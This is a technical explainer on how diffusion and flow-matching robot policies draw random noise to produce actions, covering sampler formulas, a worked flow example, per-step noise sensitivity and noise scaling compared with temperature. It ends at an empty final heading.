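# Random action sampling in diffusion and flow-matching robot policies

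## How a generative robot policy turns an observation into motion

A robot policy is a learned function that maps a robot's observations, typically camera images and its own joint positions, to its next actions. Many current policies also take a vector of random numbers as input, which the control computer redraws each time the robot needs new movements. Such a policy represents a probability distribution over actions and returns one sample from it, so it is called a generative policy. Diffusion and flow matching are two popular ways to produce the sample.

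If a robot arm reaches for a block, the block is put back where it was and the same policy runs again, the arm may follow a different path, and one of the two reaches may miss. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a pretrained policy repeatedly in one scene with different random vectors. The trajectories differed, and only some finished the task.

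In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion policy for picking up a block on a real Franka arm, a common research robot. With fresh random numbers at every call, the arm succeeded in 80% of test episodes. They then tried six random vectors, reusing a single vector throughout each episode, and the success rate depended heavily on the vector. The best vector succeeded in 49 of 50 episodes (98%), and another succeeded in only 2 of 50. The gain from 80% to 98% could owe a little to luck at this sample size, but the difference between the two vectors is too large for luck to explain, and the network, arm and task were the same for both. Ordinary operation is less extreme because the computer keeps drawing new numbers instead of reusing one good or bad vector.

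### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records what the robot observed and what the person made it do. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used between 90 and 250 demonstrations for each of four of its real-world tasks. Fitting a policy to the recorded pairs by ordinary supervised learning is called behaviour cloning, and researchers have done it for decades.

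A traditional regression policy returns one predicted action for each observation, without a random draw. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) gives the training goal for this policy as choosing the π that minimises the average of ‖π(o) − a‖², where o is an observation and a is the action the demonstrator took.

For a given observation, the single action that minimizes average squared error is the mean of the demonstrated actions. If the policy outputs action c, the average squared error is the squared distance from c to that mean plus the variance of the demonstrated actions around it. The choice of c affects only the first term, which is zero when c equals the mean.

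Suppose half the demonstrators swerve 20 cm to the left around an obstacle and the other half swerve 20 cm to the right. Predicting "20 cm left" gives a squared error of 0 on half of the examples and 1,600 (40 squared) on the rest, for an average of 800. Predicting "straight ahead" gives 400 on every example. A policy trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to go straight ahead, although nobody demonstrated it and it leads into the obstacle. Yao and colleagues give this averaging as a reason for preferring generative policies.

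Averaging hurts only when the average is itself a bad action. If ten people grasp a cup within a few millimetres of each other, the mean grasp is probably fine, and may be better than most of the ten. A policy that reproduces the whole distribution also reproduces its flaws, so the plans it samples are not all equally good. Human demonstrations contain jerks, pauses and jitter, and Wang (2026) points out in *Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal* that policies that imitate the raw recordings inherit them.

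### From noise to action

To train a diffusion policy, the computer adds a known amount of Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to a recorded action sequence, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy actions and the observation. Training repeats this at many noise levels. At run time there is no recorded action to start from, so the computer begins with pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes some of it and repeats. The result is an action sequence that resembles the demonstrations for that observation. In their real-world experiments, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels and used 10 steps at run time, which took about a tenth of a second on a desktop graphics card.

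Flow matching also turns random noise into an action, but more directly. In training, the computer draws a straight line from a random vector to a demonstrated action, picks a point on the line, and trains the network to predict the velocity (direction and speed) of travel there. After training on many such lines, the network has learned velocities that lead from noise to plausible actions. At run time, the computer picks a random starting point and follows the predicted velocities in a few short steps to produce an action.

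The procedure that does this stepping, in either method, is the sampler, and the random vector from which it starts is the initial noise. Some diffusion samplers add more noise on the way, while the standard flow-matching sampler adds none. For most purposes one formula covers both cases:

**action = F(observation, noise)**

F is the trained network together with its sampler, and it is fixed after training. All the randomness is in the second argument, which consists of the initial noise and any noise the sampler adds later. The same observation with the same noise therefore gives the same action. Pan and colleagues state this for flow policies. They built their regression policies from the same networks with the noise input set to zero, so a regression policy is the special case in which the second argument never changes.

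The formula does not specify how much the action changes when the noise changes. Yao and colleagues state that different noise implies a different action, but the difference could be as small as a tenth of a millimetre. Chi and colleagues analyse a limiting case in which the difference disappears entirely. In this case, the demonstrator always follows one fixed linear rule, moving in proportion to the current error, and the policy predicts a single step ahead. A perfectly trained diffusion policy with a sampler that adds no further noise then converges to the one correct action from any starting noise. Random input therefore produces varied actions only if the network has learned a spread of actions, whether from real disagreement between demonstrators or from imperfect training.

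### Vision-language-action models

Many of the larger robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Their builders take a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further to produce robot actions, so that a person can set the task in words.

An influential example is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, combined a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters with a separate "action expert" of 300 million and trained the result on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The large part processes the camera images and the command. The action expert takes the joint angles and a block of Gaussian noise, and in ten flow-matching steps turns the noise into the next 50 actions. The design keeps the noise out of the large part. Given the same images and words, that part computes the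 same internal representation on every run, and the random draw only affects how the robot moves in response. (A movement can of course amount to a choice of object, if two objects both fit the command.)

Flow-matching heads remain common in 2026. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) of Physical Intelligence treat π0.5, the successor to π0, as a flow policy. *MambaAct* (2026) keeps the vision-language part of π0.5 but replaces the action expert with one a tenth of the size that still uses flow matching. *VLAFlow* (2026) also starts each group of actions from Gaussian noise. Yao and colleagues classify GR00T, a model family for humanoid robots, as a flow-matching system. Patil and colleagues improved the success rates of public versions of GR00T and SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, by replacing the initial noise, so both models must start from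 noise.

Not all policies generate actions from Gaussian noise. Earlier VLAs generated actions as discrete tokens, one after another, much as a language model generates text, and *PAMAE* (2026) still lists that approach alongside diffusion and flow matching. *A1* (2026) offers a choice between a flow-matching head and a plain feed-forward one. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the flow but starts it from the robot's most recently executed actions instead of Gaussian noise. This change is meant to make training more efficient and reduce delay at run time, not to make actions repeatable, but it suggests that the Gaussian starting point is a design choice engineers can revisit.

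### The control loop

A policy generates actions one chunk at a time. An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions from one call of the policy. In each call, the robot takes an observation, and the sampler draws noise and turns it into a chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk and discards the rest, then repeats the process with a new observation and new noise.

The execution horizon is the number of actions the robot executes before switching to a new chunk. Black, Galliker and Levine describe a horizon of about half the chunk as typical. On most of its robots, π0 runs at 50 actions per second and executes 25 of its 50 predicted actions, so the policy takes in a new observation every half second. On two slower types of arm, it executes 16 actions, which takes 0.8 seconds. The arm cannot respond to changes between observations, so a longer execution horizon slows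 its reactions. A shorter one makes the robot switch chunks more often, and consecutive chunks may be inconsistent. Chi and colleagues found that 8 steps worked best for most of the tasks they tested.

A rollout is one complete execution of a task, from start to success, failure or time-out, and it can involve many random draws. The laundry-folding trials for π0 ran for up to 15,000 steps, or about five minutes. The robot executed 25 actions per chunk, so a trial could involve up to 600 draws. Patil and colleagues count 1,600 random numbers in each draw for π0 in a simulated benchmark, 32 for each of the chunk's 50 actions.

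The control loop can amplify or correct the differences these draws create. Yao and colleagues stress that differences grow. A slightly different first chunk leaves the gripper in a slightly different place, which changes the next camera image. The next chunk then differs because of both the changed image and a new random draw, and over a long task two rollouts can end up far apart. But the loop also corrects errors, because every new chunk starts from where the arm actually is. If the policy has learned to recover, a reach that drifts 2 cm off course may well come back. Which effect is stronger presumably varies by task. There is usually room to correct a reach through empty space, but much less once the gripper has knocked the block over.

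### Why roboticists started sampling

Chi and colleagues argued for diffusion policies in 2023 mostly on the grounds that they fit demonstrations well. Their standard illustration is Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target outline. At one point the robot can successfully go around the block on either the left or the right. Each route is a mode, meaning a separate cluster of likely actions. Two older methods favoured one side. A third failed to commit to either, which Chi and colleagues attributed to inconsistency from one action to the next. The diffusion policy went left or right about equally often and kept to one side within each rollout.

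Chi and colleagues explained that the initial noise helps determine which mode a sample falls into, and that the noise added during sampling lets it move between modes before it settles. Predicting a whole chunk of actions at once then keeps consecutive actions in the same mode. They also claimed that diffusion handles long action sequences well and trains stably. Neither of these advantages depends on the robot behaving differently from run to run.

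The diffusion policy's reported improvement over earlier methods averaged 46.9% across 15 tasks from four benchmarks. On a physical version of Push-T, it succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 20% and 0% for the best variants of two rival methods. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from sampling. Pan and colleagues have since disputed that the gain came from representing several modes.

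People adopted this method because it learned well from inconsistent human data, and differences between runs were a side effect. Users of an image generator want different pictures from the same prompt, but a robot needs only one good path around the block.

### Three questions about the variation

Run-to-run variation means differences between rollouts of the same policy from the same starting conditions. It raises three questions that are easy to confuse but require different evidence.

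The first is how different the actions are. To measure this, one holds the observation fixed, changes the noise, and looks at how far the motion shifts or whether the samples fall into separate modes. Patil and colleagues ran 300 fixed noise vectors in a simulated task where an arm must reach a finish line past three rows of obstacles. The arm took a wide range of routes, and in a few runs it followed one that the demonstrations did not contain. In the linear example above, the actions would not differ at all.

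The size of the difference between two motions doesn't determine whether their outcomes differ. Two arms can pass an obstacle on opposite sides and both arrive, while two grasps that look identical on video can end with one block lifted and one dropped. An overall success rate isn't enough to tell whether the random draw causes the failures. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time might fail every time from a fifth of all starting positions, or it might fail one time in five from every position. The random draw is the cause only in the second case. Yao and colleagues lean towards that explanation for the failures they saw, since other draws succeeded in the same scene. The block-picking result also suggests it, because one noise vector worked in 49 of 50 episodes, which means the network could evidently handle nearly all of those starting positions.

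Neither kind of measurement shows whether the difference is dangerous. A rollout can fail harmlessly by dropping a foam block, or succeed while passing a few centimetres from someone's hand. The danger depends on what is near the arm, how fast and forcefully it moves, what else could stop it, and how bad the worst likely samples are, which matters more than the average sample. It also depends on the alternative, since a regression policy with no sampling variation can still drive the gripper into the same table edge on every run.

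## Where the randomness enters during sampling

In the formula action = F(observation, noise), the noise can be one random vector or a hundred, depending on the sampler. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model) draws the initial noise and then adds fresh noise at almost every step. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) uses the same trained network but draws only the initial noise. The standard flow-matching sampler also draws only the initial noise.

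Reproducing a motion exactly under DDPM requires the observation and every noise vector drawn during sampling, while DDIM and flow matching require only the observation and the starting noise vector. Hardware rounding can still cause small differences.

### DDPM: fresh noise along the way

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced DDPM for generating images. Chi and colleagues adapted it to robots by replacing the image with an action chunk and giving the network the robot's observation as an extra input.

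In training, the computer mixes a recorded chunk with noise:

**x_k = √ᾱ_k · a + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε**

Here a is the recorded chunk, ε is a vector of standard Gaussian noise of the same shape, and k is the noise level, from 1 to K. The number ᾱ_k ("alpha-bar") sets the proportions of chunk and noise. It is close to 1 at level 1, where the chunk is almost clean, and close to 0 at level K, where almost nothing of the chunk remains. In the formulas below, ε_θ(x_k, o, k) is the network's estimate of ε, where o is the observation and θ is the trained weights.

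At run time, the sampler starts from x_K, which is pure Gaussian noise, and works down one level at a time:

**x_{k−1} = [x_k − (1 − α_k)/√(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε_θ(x_k, o, k)] / √α_k + σ_k · z_k**

α_k is the ratio of ᾱ_k to ᾱ_{k−1} (with ᾱ_0 = 1) and is slightly below 1. The expression in square brackets subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, and dividing by √α_k restores the scale. The last term adds fresh noise, where z_k is a new standard Gaussian vector and σ_k sets the noise's size. The final step omits this term, so the finished chunk x_0 contains no raw noise.

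Each of these denoising steps adds fresh noise because many different chunks at level k−1 could have led to the same x_k, and the first part of the formula gives only their estimated average. Adding the noise draws one possibility from around that average.

Ho and colleagues tried two settings for σ_k and got similar results. One is ideal if the data look like Gaussian noise, and the other, slightly smaller, if there is only one correct output. With their 1,000-step schedule, the larger setting falls from 0.14 at the noisiest level to about 0.01 at the cleanest, for images with pixel values between −1 and 1. Each draw is therefore small, but the sampler adds 999 of them after the initial noise.

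They also found that an image's large features appear early in denoising and its details appear late. Measurements described below show that early draws matter more than later ones in only some robot systems, although the image finding might suggest that this is true of all of them.

### DDIM: the same network with one draw

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that DDPM's training goal depends only on how much noise each x_k contains. It places no condition on how the noise at one level relates to the noise at the next. One trained network therefore supports a whole family of samplers. Each begins a step by guessing the finished chunk:

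**x̂_0 = [x_k − √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε_θ(x_k, o, k)] / √ᾱ_k**

This is the training mixture solved for a, with the network's estimate in place of the true noise. The sampler then mixes the guess with noise again, at a slightly lower level:

**x_{k−1} = √ᾱ_{k−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{k−1} − σ_k²) · ε_θ(x_k, o, k) + σ_k · z_k**

The symbols have the same meanings as before, and α in the DDIM paper is ᾱ here. The middle term adds back noise that the network has just estimated, and the last term adds new noise. A particular positive choice of σ_k gives DDPM. Setting σ_k to 0 at every step removes the last term and gives DDIM, in which sampling is deterministic after the initial noise is drawn. The parameter η scales σ_k between these two cases, from 0 for DDIM to 1 for DDPM, and is one of several ways to control the noise in a sampler.

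The formula also works if the sampler jumps down several levels at once, which let Chi and colleagues use only 10 steps on a real robot. Fresh noise does much more harm when the sampler takes few steps. Song and colleagues generated small images with one network and measured their quality with FID, where lower is better. With 10 steps, DDIM scored 13.4 and the η = 1 version scored 41.1. With 1,000 steps, the scores were 4.0 and 4.7.

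Image scores don't transfer directly to robot arms, but a robot also needs its next action chunk quickly. Patil and colleagues say DDIM became the standard choice because it samples more efficiently. Roboticists who adopted it for speed also got a sampler that produces the same output from the same inputs.

"Diffusion Policy" (Chi et al.) attributes a policy's choice between left and right partly to fresh noise added during denoising, which moves samples between modes. This explanation applies to DDPM, but the paper's real-robot experiments used DDIM, which in its standard form adds no fresh noise. Within a single action chunk on those robots, any random choice between left and right must have come from the initial noise.

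Song and colleagues also ran DDIM from the same initial noise with different numbers of steps. The images mostly shared their main features and differed in details, and 20 steps often produced an image close to the one from 1,000 steps. The initial noise seems to roughly encode the whole output, at least for images.

### Flow matching: following a velocity

Flow matching counts time in the opposite direction. Here t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the finished action. With z for the noise vector and a for the recorded action, a point on the straight training line between them is

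**I_t = t · a + (1 − t) · z**

The velocity along this line is a − z, and b_t(x | o) is the network's prediction of it at position x and time t, given the observation o. Many training lines can pass through the same position at the same time, so the best prediction under squared error is the average velocity of those lines.

At run time, the sampler sets x_0 = z and repeats one update until t reaches 1:

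**x_{t+δ} = x_t + δ · b_t(x_t | o)**

Black and colleagues set the step size δ to 0.1 for π0's ten steps, and Pan and colleagues use nine steps in most of their experiments. The update is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, and it contains no random term.

The signs in the original papers may be confusing. The π0 paper gives the training target as noise minus action, but its sampling rule only works with action minus noise, so the printed target looks like a misprint. Patil and colleagues run flow time in the opposite direction, from 1 for noise to 0 for action.

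### A flow worked by hand

The regression policy learned to drive straight into the obstacle because it averaged. A one-dimensional example shows why a flow policy, which also learns an average, doesn't do the same.

Suppose the demonstrators choose a = −1 (left) or a = +1 (right), each half the time, and the noise z is a single standard Gaussian number. A training line that passes through x at time t and ends at a must have started at z = (x − t·a)/(1 − t). Its velocity a − z is therefore (a − x)/(1 − t), which is the velocity needed to go from x to a by t = 1.

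A sampler at position x has no particular a to aim for. It needs the average of a over all the lines that pass through x. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of +1 against −1 at that position as 2·t·x/(1 − t)², and the average of a is then tanh(t·x/(1 − t)²). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0 at 0. The velocity is therefore

**b_t(x) = [tanh(t·x/(1 − t)²) − x] / (1 − t)**

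At t = 0 the tanh term vanishes and the velocity is −x, so every sample first moves toward 0, the average of the two actions, much as a regression policy would. But the tanh curve steepens as t grows, and after about t = 0.38 the outward pull near the centre exceeds the inward pull and the samples separate.

A sample that starts at exactly z = 0 stays midway between left and right, because both terms in the bracket are 0 at x = 0 at all times, which makes the velocity 0. In the obstacle example, this midway path leads to a collision. However, the probability of drawing exactly 0 from a Gaussian is zero.

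For any other start, the sign of z determines the outcome. Paths can't cross before t = 1, because the velocity field is smooth and allows only one path through each point at each time. The samples therefore keep their order. At each time, they also have the same distribution as the training points I_t, half of which converge to −1 and half to +1 as t approaches 1. The median of z is 0, so samples that start above 0 must end at +1, and those that start below 0 must end at −1.

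The exact paths for four starting values look like this:

| Time t | z = 1 | z = 0.01 | z = 0 | z = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0 | −0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.008 | 0 | −0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.008 | 0 | −0.008 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

The starting noises 0.01 and −0.01 are only 0.02 apart, and slightly closer halfway through, but they end at opposite actions. The starting noises 0.01 and 1 are about fifty times further apart and end at the same action. Patil and colleagues point out that nearby noise vectors can also lead to substantially different actions in real robot policies. They give this as a reason to search for good noise vectors by trial instead of by following gradients.

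A real sampler takes a limited number of steps, so a few draws that start near the boundary end between left and right. With the exact velocity formula and ten Euler steps, a start at 0.0001 ends at about 0.42, but only about one draw in 3,000 ends more than 0.05 away from both −1 and +1. A trained network only approximates the velocity, and if it learns a gentler curve than the true one, in-between actions will be more common.

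The boundary exists only because the demonstrators went different ways. If every demonstrator had gone right, the velocity would be (1 − x)/(1 − t) and every starting noise would end at +1. The example doesn't show how often trained robot policies contain such a boundary, which would have to be measured.

Deterministic sampling gives identical outputs for identical inputs, but nearly identical inputs can still give very different outputs. In the example, suppose a slightly different camera image leads the network to put the chance of going right at 51% instead of 50%. The boundary then moves from 0 to about −0.025, so a starting noise of −0.01, which used to send the robot left, now sends it right.

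In the same two-action problem, an ideal DDPM's choice depends almost entirely on the fresh noise added during sampling, whereas the flow's choice depends entirely on the initial noise. Ho and colleagues designed DDPM's noising process so that x_K holds almost no information about the data. In their schedule √ᾱ_K is about 0.006, so only 0.6% of the original action's size is left in the mixture. An ideal DDPM runs this process backwards and reproduces the same weak link between noise and action. From an initial noise of 1, it would end at +1 in about 50.3% of runs and at −1 in the rest, while the flow would always end at +1. Over many runs with new initial noise, both samplers choose each action half the time, so someone watching the robot choose could not tell them apart.

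Song and colleagues note that DDPM sampling can also turn one initial noise into highly diverse images. A real policy's network is imperfect, so its actions may depend more on the initial noise than a perfect network's would. Still, fixing only the initial noise of a DDPM policy is not a reliable way to make the robot repeat its actions.

### Which draws change the result

In a sampler that adds noise at every step, some draws may have no lasting effect, because later steps can undo them. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Diversity Windows*, tested this one step at a time. They generated an output and stored all the noise used. Then they ran the sampler again with a new draw for the noise added at one step, keeping the observation or task, the initial noise and the noise at all other steps the same. The distance between the two final outputs shows how much that draw mattered,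 and averaging over many repetitions gives a sensitivity for each step.

The test covered five configurations. One plans a path through a two-dimensional maze (Maze2D) in 256 denoising steps. Two plan motions for a robot arm in 25 steps; one receives only the start and the goal, while the other also uses a cost function to guide the sampler towards better plans. The last two are Push-T policies that take 100 steps, one built on a Transformer and the other on a convolutional network. Only the Push-T systems are policies in the sense used here, since they repeatedly turn camera images into action chunks during a task. The other three plan a whole trajectory from a given start to a given goal.

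The test takes a lot of computation. For each Push-T policy, Lakhani and colleagues used ten observations from each of ten episodes and made ten replacement draws at each of the 100 steps, which produced 100,000 altered chunks. The Transformer policy's chunk holds ten positions of two coordinates each, so sampling one chunk under the DDPM rule above takes 2,000 random numbers, of which only 20 belong to the initial noise.

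The maze planner and the arm planners were most sensitive early in denoising, when the sample was still mostly noise. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in images. Both Push-T policies were most sensitive near the end, when the chunk was almost clean. The Transformer's sensitivity was concentrated sharply in the last steps.

Lakhani and colleagues also compared the size of each disturbance just after it entered with its size in the final output. In the Push-T policies, early disturbances shrank by several orders of magnitude. In the arm planners, they also shrank a lot, but enough remained to outweigh the late ones. In the maze planner, some early disturbances kept their size or grew.

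Lakhani and colleagues do not establish why the systems differ, but they suggest that the learned network and the information it receives may play a part. Plausibly, the camera image already limits the Push-T chunk to a narrow range of actions. Later steps would then pull a disturbed sample back to almost the same actions, and only the last few draws would affect the result because too few steps remain to correct them. A planner that knows only the start and the goal may have several possible routes, and early noise could decide between them. If this is right, most Push-T observations in the test had no sharp left-or-right boundary like the one in the two-action flow. But the sensitivities are averages over many observations, so they could easily hide rare cases in which early noise flips the robot's direction.

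Late noise still affected what the robot did. Lakhani and colleagues doubled the fresh noise in ten of the Transformer policy's denoising steps. When those steps came at the end, the block's path varied more between successful runs, although the size of the increase differed widely between tasks. The average variation hardly changed when they came at the start or in the middle.

### Making the unimportant steps deterministic

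If many draws barely matter, a sampler can skip them and save time. Lakhani and colleagues built a hybrid for the arm planners that keeps DDPM steps where the measured sensitivity is high and takes larger DDIM steps elsewhere. They compared it with a version that moves the DDPM steps to the middle of denoising, and with DDIM throughout. The table shows averages over six new tasks. A plan counts as feasible if it reaches the goal without a collision, and a higher spread means the feasible plans differ more from each other.

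| Planner | Sampler | Network evaluations | Feasible plans out of 50 | Spread of feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | DDPM throughout | 25 | 20 | 4.6 |
| Unguided | Hybrid, early DDPM steps kept | 10 | 21 | 5.1 |
| Unguided | Hybrid, middle DDPM steps kept | 10 | 12 | 13.4 |
| Unguided | DDIM throughout | 10 | 12 | 13.1 |
| Guided | DDPM throughout | 25 | 46 | 6.5 |
| Guided | Hybrid, early DDPM steps kept | 15 | 45 | 6.5 |
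| Guided | Hybrid, middle DDPM steps kept | 15 | 34 | 13.5 |
| Guided | DDIM throughout | 15 | 27 | 13.7 |

The hybrid needed 60% fewer network evaluations for the unguided planner and 40% fewer for the guided one, which also kept its DDPM steps in the late, guided part of denoising. A more cautious unguided version with ten DDPM steps needed 44% fewer. Lakhani and colleagues detected no consistent change in feasibility, cost or spread compared with full DDPM. However, they tested only six tasks, and results varied widely between them (the figure of 20 feasible plans has a standard deviation of 19), so they could have missed a moderate loss.

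The time saved was less predictable than the number of evaluations. The guided planner took only 5% less time, because the guidance calculation takes up most of its running time. The unguided planner took 85% less time with 60% fewer evaluations. Fewer evaluations alone should not save that much, so some other difference between the two programs probably contributed.

The version with DDPM steps in the middle did much worse, so the placement of those steps clearly matters, but it's less clear that the noise is the reason. Moving the DDPM steps also moves where the sampler takes small steps, and small steps at the start might help even without fresh noise. Running small DDIM steps in the early region would separate the two explanations.

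DDIM adds no noise after the start, yet its feasible plans differed from one another more than twice as much as those from full DDPM, and fewer of its plans were feasible. A deterministic sampler still starts from new noise each time, and with so few steps its errors may well push samples further apart. Removing the fresh noise makes a plan repeatable from a known starting vector, but it does not necessarily make plans from different starting vectors more alike.

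The reported savings come only from the arm planners. For the Push-T policies, the measured sensitivities suggest the opposite order, with deterministic steps first and DDPM steps last. Many robot policies have less to gain from a hybrid because they already use ten-step DDIM or flow-matching sampling, which adds no fresh noise.

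## What temperature means for these policies

Temperature is a number that controls how strongly a random choice favors its likely options. It has an exact definition for policies that pick discrete action tokens. For diffusion and flow-matching policies, people often use the word for a factor that scales the noise, which is usually not the same thing.

A token policy gives each possible token i a score ℓ_i, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

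**p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)**

At temperature T = 1, the policy samples from the distribution it learned, and as T approaches 0, it always picks the most likely token. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and T = 0.25, raising each to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 0.97 and 0.03.

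An action usually takes several tokens, and the standard sampler applies T to each token in turn, which differs from applying T to the probabilities of whole actions. Suppose the first token is A with a 60% chance, which leads equally often to two different actions, or B with a 40% chance, which always leads to the same action. The most likely action starts with B (40%, against 30% for each of the other two), but a policy with T near 0 picks A.

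### Why there is no built-in dial

For a continuous distribution p(a), tempering means sampling from

**p_T(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/T)**

where the right-hand side is rescaled so that the total probability is 1. Tempering a single Gaussian with standard deviation σ keeps its mean and changes its standard deviation to √T · σ, so T = 0.25 halves the spread.

A token policy lists a probability for every option, so a computer can easily raise them to a power. A diffusion or flow policy provides only a direction in which to move the sample at each noise level. In diffusion, this direction comes from the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy action. Dividing the score by T at every step looks like the obvious solution, but the correct factor changes during denoising. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models*, derive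 it for a single Gaussian of standard deviation σ. Written with T, the factor is

**r = (η σ² + 1) / (η T σ² + 1)**

where η is the signal-to-noise ratio of the partly denoised sample. At the start the sample is almost pure noise, η is near 0 and r is near 1. By the end η is very large and r approaches 1/T.

Practitioners usually do something simpler and multiply the noise by a constant k, the noise scale. They may scale the initial noise, DDPM's fresh noise, or both. From here on, k refers to the noise scale and not to the noise level in the DDPM formulas.

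The standard flow sampler has no fresh noise to scale, but engineers sometimes add some for reinforcement learning, which requires the probability of each sampled action. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds noise at each of ten steps and reports all its evaluations at a noise scale of 0.25. Success rates measured with added noise are not directly comparable with those from the standard deterministic sampler.

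### One cluster of actions

Scaling the noise is equivalent to tempering when the policy has learned a single Gaussian. An ideal flow turns the noise z into the action μ + σz, so replacing z with kz gives μ + kσz, which has a standard deviation of kσ. Tempering gives a standard deviation of √T · σ, so the two match when T = k².

The same rule holds for DDPM if k multiplies every noise draw, because the finished action is then the mean plus a weighted sum of all the draws. Scaling only the initial noise of an ideal DDPM would have almost no effect, since the fresh noise added during sampling nearly erases the influence of the initial noise.

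Some evidence suggests that real policies can behave in this roughly linear way. *ε̃* (2026) reports that in π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the same noise vector shifts actions in similar directions under different conditions, and that reversing the vector's sign tends to reverse the shift. However, reversing the noise in the two-action flow would also reverse the action, swapping left for right, so the result is consistent with a single Gaussian but doesn't rule out separate modes.

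### Several clusters of actions

In the two-action flow, the sign of the noise determines whether the robot goes left or right, even if the demonstrations vary slightly around each route. Multiplying the noise by any k above 0 doesn't change its sign, so the split stays at 50/50. A robot with a very low noise scale can still go left on one run and right on the next.

If the two clusters are equally wide, exact tempering also keeps the split even, but it gives different actions within each cluster than shrinking the noise does. Small noise values lie near the boundary between left and right. Because the flow keeps samples in order, shrinking the noise pushes them toward the inner edge of each cluster. With k = 0.5 in one dimension, the average action in each cluster moves inward by about 0.7 of the cluster's standard deviation. The spread falls to about 73% of its original size, whereas tempering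 at T = 0.25 would halve it without moving the average. In the obstacle example, the inner edges are closest to the obstacle. Halving the noise also roughly doubles the small share of draws that a ten-step sampler leaves between the routes.

If the clusters are equally narrow but have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the boundary lies at z = −0.52, with the larger cluster above it. At k = 0.5, only draws that were below −1.05 before scaling end up in the smaller cluster, so the larger one receives about 85% of samples. Exact tempering at T = 0.25 gives it about 97%, as with the two tokens.

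When the demonstrations form three clusters, scaling down the noise can favour the least common one. Suppose 45% of the demonstrations go left, 10% go through a narrow gap in the middle and 45% go right. The policy goes through the gap when the noise is between −0.126 and 0.126. Halving the noise raises the share of samples that do so from 10% to 20%, and scaling it by k = 0.1 raises the share to 79%. Exact tempering at T = 0.25 would cut the share to about 0.1%. A low noise scale therefore favours whichever action the centre of the noise distribution maps to, even if the demonstrators rarely took it.

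Exact tempering favors regions of high probability density, not clusters with high total probability. If the 30% cluster were a quarter as wide as the 70% cluster, tempering at T = 0.25 would put 68% of samples in the narrower cluster.

Xu and colleagues aim for a third result, which they call local temperature: shrinking each mode without changing its weight. Their method approximates this by applying the factor r at each step, with σ as an adjustable guess at the width of a mode. They prove that the approximation improves as the modes move further apart. The table compares the three ideal results in one dimension, with equally narrow clusters.

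| Method | Larger cluster, originally 70% | Middle cluster, originally 10% | Spread within each of two equal clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tempering, T = 0.25 | 97% | 0.1% | 50% of original |
| Initial noise scaled by 0.5 | 85% | 20% | 73%, shifted inward |
| Local temperature, T = 0.25 | 70% | 10% | 50% of original |

Scaling only the fresh noise similarly biases samples toward the centre. When Xu and colleagues tried it on a toy distribution of equally common clusters, too many samples landed in the central clusters and too few in the rest. They attribute this to the constant scaling factor, which suppresses exploration too much early in denoising, when the sample is still finding a cluster, and too little at the end. Their method kept the clusters about equally common and also works with deterministic samplers. They report that sharper sampling improved accuracy in robot manipulation.

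### Early tests of reduced noise

In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of low-temperature sampling for control. They used the Decision Diffuser, a planner that generates a sequence of future states and then infers the action that leads to the next one, and multiplied the variance of both the initial and the fresh noise by the same factor. A variance factor of 0.5 corresponds to k = 0.71, and for a single Gaussian it would equal tempering at T = 0.5.

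They tested three factors on Hopper-Medium-Expert, a dataset for a simulated one-legged robot:

| Variance factor | Average return | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 111.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 107.1 | 3.5 |

Less noise gave more consistent returns, but removing all of it (a special case of fixed noise) gave the lowest average return. If the spreads are standard errors, as in the paper's main results, a temperature of 0.5 fairly clearly did better than 0, but its advantage over 1 could easily be chance. These results come from a single simulated task, so they don't establish that 0.5 is a good setting for other robots.

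Prasad, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Policy*, trained a network to do in one step what a diffusion policy does in many. The starting noise for this kind of model normally has a standard deviation equal to the highest noise level used in training. They used 1 instead, so samples began much closer to the centre, and they report better performance. They suggest that central starts avoid outliers and keep the sample within the range the network was trained on. They used the change to raise the success rate, which alone doesn't show that the robot's motions became more alike.

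### Less noise per step

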